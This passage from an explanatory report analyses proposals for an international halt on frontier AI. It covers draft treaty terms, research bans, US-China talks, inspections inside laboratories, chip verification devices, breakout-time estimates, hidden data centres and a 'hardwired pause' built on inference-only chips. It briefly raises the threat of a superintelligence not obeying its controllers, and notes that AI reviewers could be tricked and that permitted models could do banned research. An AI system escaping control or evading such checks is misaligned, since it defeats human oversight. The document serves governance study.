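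Some evidence suggests that a cap on compute would itself slow algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help large models much more than small ones. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might yield only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. But the treaty permits training runs 100 million times larger than these, so researchers could probably still find many of the improvements that matter.

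### Why the draft restricts research

A 1,000-fold gap would last 17 years if governments held *a* to 1.5, and 30 years if they held it to about 1.26. Governments cannot rely on a compute limit to do this, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would classify each line of research as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and no country could fund, publish or teach it, or host the computers for it.

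Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the draft and lists 28 ways to check compliance, but does not try to decide which research to ban.

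That omission matters because, as Cappelen and colleagues pointed out, it is hard to define what a ban should cover. For example, someone developing a better drug-discovery model might also find a training method that makes other models more capable. The draft leaves the definition to officials, who can revise it as the field changes, but a researcher may not know whether a project is legal until an official decides.

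The ban could also slow the safety research that is supposed to end the halt, because a discovery about how models learn might help people control them and also train them with less compute. If officials banned all such research, the halt would last longer, but if they allowed generous exceptions, the compute limit would stop working sooner.

In the United States, a ban on publication might be unconstitutional. The nearest precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether that law violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues cite such precedents to show that restrictions are politically possible, but accept that these precedents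 do not prove restrictions would work.

AI systems that do research are a newer problem for inspectors. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If companies are now close to automating AI research, a permitted model running on permitted chips could do banned research. Inspectors would then have to check what models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

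### A new paradigm that needs little compute

Everything so far assumes that dangerous AI will come from today's approach of training large neural networks on huge amounts of data (deep learning). Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would not be robust if another approach succeeded, because that approach would probably need far less compute. A few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop it, and neither chip registers nor interviews with well-known scientists would reliably find them.

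People learn from far less data than current models do, which is one reason to think a more data-efficient approach to AI exists. A halt could encourage the search for it, because ambitious researchers would look for methods the rules did not cover. The draft treaty therefore lets officials extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI.

The possibility of a cheap method is still not a good reason to leave the expensive one unrestricted. If nobody finds a cheap method for 20 years, the treaty could delay frontier development by up to 20 years. The objection does count against treating a halt as permanent protection. It is also a reason to spend some of that time on safety research, not just enforcement, because the research would still be useful if the treaty suddenly stopped working.

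### What the United States and China have agreed

The draft treaty needs both powers to sign at the same time, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to do so. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still say that the political will is missing.

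They therefore sketch a route in six stages:

1. The two heads of state make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
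4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Developers build it with the safeguards in place.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an agreement that resembles a small part of stage two. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI", but neither quoted passage mentions limits on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides were due to meet by November.

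InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need a law or other system requiring its own companies to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement in the United States if Congress passed it.

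On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the dialogue had begun, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The dialogue does not commit either country to stop anything, but such an exchange would be useful preparation for a treaty, since governments cannot agree on a dangerous level of capability without a common way to measure it.

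Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A halt would require America to give up an advantage it already has and China to give up one it hopes to gain. China might find this easier to accept, because the limit would also make America's much larger stock of chips less useful.

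Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would agree if they understood the danger, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction should motivate them. But specialists disagree about whether the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, supposing that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Even leaders who accept that the risk is high may refuse to sign if they expect the other side to cheat.

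The incident channel might eventually change this. If each government learns about failures in the other's laboratories, both may come to see AI as a common danger. The channel could also have the opposite effect if officials treat every report as evidence of how far ahead the other country is.

A treaty between the two would still have to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest country would probably catch up with the current frontier in a couple of years. To get other countries to join, they propose offering access to chips and sanctioning those that refuse.

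### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful AI, end America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information to inspectors, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the danger of extinction outweighs all of this.

Weighing the drawbacks of a halt against the full risk of extinction overstates the case for a halt, because a treaty may remove only part of that risk. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent without a treaty and 6 percent with one that might break down, the treaty is worthwhile only if cutting the risk by four percentage points outweighs its drawbacks.

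The longer the halt lasts, the more useful AI people would lose. In the first years they would still have existing models, many of which they have barely begun to use, as well as new specialised ones. After 20 years the loss could be enormous, because more general systems might have cured diseases that the specialised ones could not. A short halt would sacrifice less, but Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough.

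A treaty that halts frontier development would end America's lead, a loss mainly for Americans. If the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it, being first is worth nothing. If the United States could control it, giving up the lead would be a large sacrifice, and American officials would want far better proof of Chinese compliance than they would for an ordinary trade agreement.

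Scher and colleagues argue that the risk of authoritarian abuse is worse without a treaty, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That concentration of power would be frightening, but it could happen only if the system obeyed them, and the main argument for the halt is that it probably wouldn't. The concern therefore adds less to the case for a treaty than it seems to.

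The treaty would give governments new powers over researchers and data centres whether or not superintelligence was near. It would also put two governments in charge of rules for the whole world. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. These would help most in countries where courts can already restrain the government, and so would help less in China, whose consent is essential to the treaty.

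## Checking a slowdown with inspectors inside the laboratories

The draft treaty lets the United States and China each block an inspection on its own territory. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would keep American inspectors inside China's frontier AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, published the plan in AI Frontiers a week after the AI company employees' letter.

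### What the inspectors would see

Inspectors could walk around laboratories and data centres and question the staff. They could also read, but not change, each company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja think companies could arrange this quickly, because most already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. AI systems would search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

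An unapproved training run would appear in the compute records as a large block of chips doing undeclared work. Inspectors would look for AI systems doing research on their own by checking what each job is for, starting with the jobs that use the most compute. They could enforce limits on post-training by testing a model before and after it, and by reading the training data to see which skills the company wants to improve. The limits might, for example, permit training in medicine but not in coding.

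Two governments that badly wanted a slowdown could start with human inspectors and develop better monitoring tools during it. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades. Sceptics say that countries will accept only monitoring that protects their secrets, and that no such technology can yet withstand a determined state. Choussat and Khoja agree that the technology isn't ready but argue that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for it.

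The warhead comparison leaves out the risk that an inspector who reads an AI company's code will learn how to build a better AI system. Counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build a better warhead.

### What the rival would learn

Choussat and Khoja reply that states can steal these secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) supports the AI Futures Project's view that companies can't yet keep a determined state out.

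An inspector with access to all the code could get nearly every secret at once, while a thief gets only some of them, late, and can't be sure of getting the rest. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and four of those months come from methods that China hasn't yet obtained. If inspectors passed those methods on, the lead could shrink to two months. This matters little while the slowdown lasts, but if the agreement collapsed, the United States would re-enter the race with only that smaller lead. The leading country therefore loses more from inspections than the one behind.

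*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a way to check a company's code while revealing fewer of its secrets to inspectors. An AI system would read the code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a breach. Inspectors would have less reason to believe this result than if they had read the code themselves, because they would have to trust that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer.

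### Bribed and misled inspectors

Bribery is a smaller problem with these inspectors than with a country's own auditors, because each inspector works for a government that wants to know about breaches. A company would have to bribe everyone likely to notice. Rewards for reporting breaches would make those bribes more expensive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A government could still misuse its inspectors by telling them to spy or to report breaches that never happened.

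Misleading inspectors would be easier than bribing them, because inspectors would depend on records from the company's own systems. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own records, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack. A company trying to deceive inspectors could make their search much harder.

Adding inspectors helps only if they have different sources of evidence. If five inspectors each have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing a breach, the chance that at least one notices is about 92 percent. If all five rely on the same falsified log, that chance may be no better than 40 percent. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the company doesn't control, such as electricity readings and private conversations with staff.

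Inspectors would also struggle to find small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors who begin with the largest jobs would miss work on that scale, but they would be much more likely to notice when somebody used the results in a large training run.

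### Devices that check chips

Technical verification is meant to show that a company is keeping the rules without revealing its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could combine devices with human sources, so that one method might catch what another missed.

With attestation, a chip keeps a record of what it has run and signs the record with a secret key built into the hardware. A network tap copies data travelling between machines so a verifier can compare it with the work the company declared. To prove a claim about a workload, the company saves its training run at many points, and the verifier repeats some steps on a trusted computer. If 2 percent of the steps are false and the verifier repeats 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false one is about 87 percent.

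| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Some features exist; the full method has unsolved problems | By tampering with the chip or its supply |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Small demonstrations still in planning | By disguising traffic or compromising the device |
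| Proofs about workloads | Whether a declared run happened as described | Tests against deliberate forgery still unsolved | By designing false code or data to pass the check |
| Power meters | How hard the chips are working | Engineers could add them to existing sites | By doing forbidden work that uses the same power |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any breach | Available now | By using loyal staff who lie well |

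Network taps are cheapest at the boundary of a data centre, where relatively little data passes. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their initial cost there is less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps inside the data centre would reveal more about training but would have to handle far more data.

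Estimates of when all this could be ready vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account of the plan at the centre of *AI 2040*, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the most optimistic experts think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars before states could use hardware to check each other, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

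The short estimates assume an effort that has barely begun. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes researchers who are still planning small demonstrations. A slowdown that started next year would have to rely mainly on people, as Choussat and Khoja propose. It could add simple devices such as power meters early, but a power meter can't tell a permitted computation from a forbidden one that uses the same power.

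### Breakout time

Breakout time is the period between a breach and a dangerous result. Other countries have to discover the breach, confirm it, agree on a response and stop the project within that time. Even excellent inspectors are of little use if they report only after the dangerous model is finished.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. With *N* chips, the run takes

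*t* = (5 × 10²⁶) / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

For 100,000 chips that is 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. For 10,000 chips it is about four years. If governments need 60 days to confirm a breach and stop it, they must discover the 100,000-chip project within its first 85 days.

Algorithmic progress shortens both times. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, a run that starts a year from now would take 48 days on 100,000 chips and 16 months on 10,000. The larger project would finish before governments could stop it, even if they discovered it on the first day. If the smaller project started three years from now, it would take 54 days, and governments would be too late to stop it as well.

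A country that plans to cheat can also gain by waiting. With 10,000 chips and today's methods, a training run started now would take four years. If the country left the chips switched off for 16 months and then trained for 11 months with better methods, it would finish in 27 months. Other countries would then have 11 months to notice the run instead of four years. This gain depends on methods improving during the slowdown, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research.

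A project normally needs many experiments before a training run. Having fewer chips slows these experiments too, though not in proportion. The AI Futures Project's best guess in *Plan A*, a post on further research, is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make runaway self-improvement about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

### Sites nobody has declared

Inspectors in known companies would not be present in a secret government laboratory, but they might notice signs of one, such as several of a company's best researchers leaving at the same time. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden sites by comparing chip manufacturers' sales records with the chips that countries declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use.

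Production records show how many chips exist, but not necessarily where they are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers brought chips with the computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. If China declared all but 100,000 H100s' worth of these chips, the United States could not tell from the total that any were missing, because its own estimate would be too uncertain.

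There are similar gaps worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even when investigators know who owns the chips, they may not know where the chips are.

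The chance of finding a site depends heavily on its size:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer might notice | Training time today | Training time after three years of threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very large power and cooling equipment | 145 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 4 years | 54 days |
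| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 40 years | 18 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 400 years | 15 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them, but that the chances of finding smaller sites are sharply lower. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

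They are much less confident about deliberately hidden sites. They think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 chips but cannot rule it out, and they give no probability of detection. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic about finding a site of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one reason for caution. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might not need the public grid.

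The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Plan A*. With today's 20 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. The training run in the example would take two years with the smaller number and 52 days with the larger.

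Small sites are harder to find, but they have to stay hidden for longer because training takes longer with fewer chips. Suppose searchers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a site with 100,000 chips and a 3 percent chance of finding one with 10,000, and governments again need 60 days to respond. The chance of stopping the project in time is about 25 percent for the larger site and 75 percent for the smaller one. But if the owner of the smaller site waits for better methods that shorten training to 11 months, and nobody can detect the chips while they are off, the chance of stopping that project falls to about 24 percent.

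A suspicion also has to lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host may not refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no country has ever used this right.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015, Iran and six other countries agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme. Negotiators had designed the limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The agreement was meant to raise this from two to three months to at least a year, and keep it there for at least a decade.

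Natural uranium contains very little of the form used in bombs, so Iran used centrifuges to enrich it. Breakout time depended on how much enrichment remained and how fast the centrifuges could do it, just as training time depends on the remaining compute and the number of chips. The agreement reduced Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, so Iran would have more enrichment left to do if it tried to build a bomb.

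Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's declared enrichment plants and tracked uranium from the mines onward. They could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which made it harder to equip a secret plant. If Iran refused them access to an undeclared site, the dispute procedure could take up to 24 days.

Verification worked, but it could not keep the United States in the agreement. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 even though the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. *Introducing Plan A* says the agreement operated for barely two years. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and restricted inspectors' access in 2021. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

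Whole-Lab Inspection would provide inspectors but wouldn't limit computing capacity. If a country expelled the inspectors from data centres with a million chips, everyone would know about the breach immediately. But if the country could use those chips together, it would complete the training run in the example in about two weeks. To have a useful breakout time, an agreement would also need to limit the number of chips or make them physically unable to train models.

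Software is harder to control than uranium. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year as researchers publish better methods, while the work needed to enrich a given amount of uranium does not. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, but no country can give up a model that anyone can download, so a cheat can always start from the best open one. A better AI model can also speed up the research on its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster.

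Evidence can also disappear faster in an AI laboratory than at a nuclear site. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find weeks later, so a 24-day delay before an inspection was tolerable. Someone who had trained a forbidden model could copy the weights elsewhere and erase the originals within hours.

Because of these differences, negotiators would need a much larger safety margin for AI. If methods improve threefold each year and the agreement sets a fixed limit on chips, a breakout time of one year today shrinks to about two weeks after three years. To still be a year by then, the breakout time would have to start at 27 years. In the example, that would leave a country only about 1,500 chips for training.

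## Stopping production of chips that can train models

If a pause relies on inspections, a country that expels the inspectors still has its chips. Twenty-six researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in early October 2026, which would gradually remove the chips that can train frontier models but let people keep using existing AI. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more.

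### How the pause would work

The plan has four parts:

1. Governments stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, such as the Nvidia chips in today's large data centres.
2. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These run approved models, and their design makes them useless in practice for training new ones.
3. Owners register their existing chips, inspectors check that nobody trains with them, and governments retire them as inference-only chips become available.
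4. Some training may continue in "scientific preserves", where researchers use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work under international supervision.

Stopping production addresses a weakness of pauses that restrict only how people use their chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep adding chips during a pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier, even though the frontier hasn't moved. Suppose the world has 30 million chips, the total doubles every year, and 0.1 percent always escape inspection. The number of uninspected chips then grows from 30,000 to 960,000 in five years, whereas it would stay at 30,000 if production stopped.

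The plan would also lengthen breakout time, because a country that had retired its training-capable chips would have to make new ones before it could start a forbidden training run.

### What a decade requires

Eichengreen and colleagues say the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, but they don't give a rate. They expect training a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra to take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. As a rough estimate, if it takes 300,000 chips one year, someone with 30,000 hidden chips could train the model in a year once the compute it requires has fallen tenfold. With 3,000 chips, the requirement would have to fall a hundredfold.

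| Yearly fall in the compute required | Years until 30,000 hidden chips are enough | Years until 3,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With 30,000 hidden chips, a pause can last a decade only if the yearly progress factor stays at or below about 1.26. Most estimates of recent progress are between 2 and 6, and some are far higher. Counting the chips more accurately can't by itself make a decade possible, because at threefold yearly progress even 300 hidden chips would be enough to break the pause after 6.3 years.

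The pause would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since researchers need chips for experiments and companies have little reason to make training more efficient when they can't train. But a state that planned to cheat would still look for better methods. To last a decade, the pause would probably need restrictions on research like those in the draft treaty.

### Who makes the chips

A handful of companies control each step of production, according to Koopmanschap and Barten and, for the mirrors, Eichengreen and colleagues:

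| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany), the only supplier |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
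| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | TSMC, with no alternative at comparable scale |

The governments of these few countries could stop production if they agreed to, and controls on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would disrupt the supply of other chips much less than closing the most advanced factories. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Closing the most advanced factories would therefore mostly stop production of chips for phones and computers.

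Governments might be able to exempt inference-only chips from a production ban. TrendForce (2026) describes designs that store a model's weights in read-only memory inside the chip and use other on-chip memory for data that changes. If these designs don't need high-bandwidth memory, governments could restrict that memory and still let factories make the chips.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that controlling a bottleneck gives less power when customers already hold large stocks or can build replacements quickly. The supply chain therefore gives governments strong control over chips that will be made in 2030, but very little over the millions that companies already own.

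### How fast China is catching up

China can't buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each wafer several times. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that these chipmakers own at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. About 40 percent of the advanced chips they make this way are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

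That could change during the pause. China imported about 90 immersion systems, the more advanced type of DUV machine, in each of the last two years. At that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Chinese companies' share of China's chipmaking tool market has also risen, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

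The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up Chinese work on rival machines (*ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, The Vanguard USA). ASML has an interest in opposing the bill, but Dassen may be right. The law could slow China for a few years but leave it less dependent on foreign suppliers by the end of a ten-year pause.

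Holliday and Fithian avoid this difficulty by assuming that both countries want to pause, provided each can check on the other. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. There is little sign of agreement so far. Chinese researchers have answered OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for a slowdown by proposing targeted safeguards instead, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026).

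China would gain something from the plan, because the United States would have to retire far more chips. But if the agreement later collapsed, the United States and its allies could rebuild their stocks much faster. China would therefore want to keep expanding its chip industry during the pause, and the United States would want the agreement to forbid that expansion.

### Whether inference-only chips can help to train

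To train a model, a developer runs it on some data, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the first step. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations that the other steps require. This is hard because working out the adjustments consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which inference also does, so a chip that can multiply any two matrices quickly can, in principle, train a model.

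Designers therefore have to restrict something besides the arithmetic. They could fix the weights permanently into the chip, make the chip run only models with a regulator's digital signature, or slow the connections between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in training, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so slow connections would be a serious obstacle. A chip designed for inference, such as Microsoft's new Maia 300, also has to make training impractical.

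Inference-only chips, which can run a model but not train one, could still do part of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, which only requires inference, and then its weights are adjusted. If the attempts took 80 percent of the compute and inference-only chips could handle them, a covert project would need only a fifth as many training-capable chips.

Fixed weights largely prevent a chip from being used for reinforcement learning. After each adjustment to the weights, the model has to make its next attempts with the new ones, and the chip contains only the old ones. A chip that accepts new weights after checking a signature can be used for reinforcement learning if someone breaks the check.

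Neither restriction stops anyone from using an approved model to produce training data. The model could write millions of worked solutions, and somebody could use hidden chips to train a different model on them. Chinese laboratories already use this method, called distillation, to make up for a shortage of compute, according to Chan's written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, but it can do more in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and keep only the correct ones.

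Approved models could do AI research, as they could under the draft treaty. *AI breakout time* observes that the more capable models are when a pause begins, the less time a cheater needs to advance beyond them. Astra-level models running on millions of cheap chips might find better training methods, which would shorten the pause.

Capabilities could rise during the pause without any training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how companies have turned to inference-time reasoning, in which a model uses more computation on each question. Inference-only chips would make that computation cheaper. The pause therefore restricts what people can do with existing models much less tightly than it restricts the creation of new ones.

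Fixing the weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If an approved model turned out to be dangerous, the chips' owners couldn't retrain it and would have to switch off or replace the chips. *AI baked into silicon* reports that the chip company Taalas can put a new model into its design in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers. Factories could therefore start making corrected chips fairly soon, but replacing millions of installed chips would take much longer.

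*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a Chinese chip design that builds a language model's weights into the hardware to save energy. Hardwired chips like this might be popular even without a pause if frontier models didn't go out of date so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback, which is the main commercial one, because the approved models would stay current for years. It would also protect the companies that own those models from new competitors, so Eichengreen and colleagues want regulation to stop these companies from exploiting their position.

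### The chips that already exist

In October 2026 the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's median estimate. China had about one million from its own designers and could rent almost another million in Southeast Asia. These numbers are very uncertain. Fithian says training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, so American companies have enough for hundreds of such runs at once.

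Governments can't simply wait for these chips to wear out. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, but the servers can last longer. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, about 35 percent of them, or more than 10 million, would still work after a decade.

Replacing existing chips with inference-only ones would be quicker. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much work as an H100, so that is about 17 million H100-equivalents. If factories made inference-only chips at the same rate, they could replace the American stock in a little under two years, once designers had a chip ready for mass production.

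Chip owners would expect compensation. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Owners would lose less than such sums, because they already use many of their chips for inference and could keep doing so until replacements arrived.

During those years, inspectors would have to make sure owners used training-capable chips only for inference. Fithian says that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this but that the tools aren't yet solid. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests some measures that might be enough, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, but reports no known demonstration that meets the required standard. The plan is therefore most vulnerable at the start, when the existing stock is largest and verification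 is least mature.

The plan also needs a nearly complete count of existing chips. Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that he and his co-authors found governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. Fithian argues that chips are expensive and that businesses report them to claim tax deductions.

That is a good argument about American companies, but it doesn't apply to smugglers, because they don't claim the deductions. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the indictment of a Californian server business owner, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to send more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. In this case and others, investigators worked out the route months or years later.

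Koopmanschap and Barten expected investigators to lose track of around a million of the 20 million chips in their count. To account for 99.9 percent of all the chips, governments would have to find 98 percent of that million. They could find far more than they can today if China helped, because Chinese officials could trace many of the smuggled chips. But a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would start by leaving those chips off its list.

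### Other ways to control the hardware

Governments could also control chips by building limits into them, by banning new AI chips altogether, or by dismantling the industry that makes them.

| Approach | What it stops | Main costs | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | New training-capable chips, and later the use of old ones | Designing new chips; compensating owners | About two years to rebuild the stock |
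| Limits built into chips | Unlicensed use of new chips | Redesigning chips; dependence on whoever issues licences | Very easy |
| Moratorium on new AI chips | Growth in computing capacity | Scarcer AI services; idle factories | Months, if factories keep their staff and machines |
| Dismantling the supply chain | New advanced chips of every kind | Shortages across the electronics industry | Many years |

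The simplest built-in limit is a licence that expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of security blocks into each chip that each check for a current licence. An earlier version used the chip's existing firmware, which would be faster to introduce, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component. A more flexible approach, flexHEG, adds a tamper-resistant casing and a secure processor that can check the chip's work against rules.

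These limits would let governments stop training on short notice without giving up the hardware, so they are the closest thing to the off switch that MIRI wants. If a licence required approval from both the United States and China, neither could lift a pause alone. However, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew the licence. A country would be reckless to run hospitals or power stations on such chips without some guarantee against that. The limits also would not affect the 30 million chips that companies already have, unless the companies replace them.

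A moratorium on new AI chips could begin sooner, because it requires no new inventions. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for one because nobody can recall stolen model weights, while governments can still control hardware. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that inspectors could let factories keep making phone chips, because AI chips are recognisably different.

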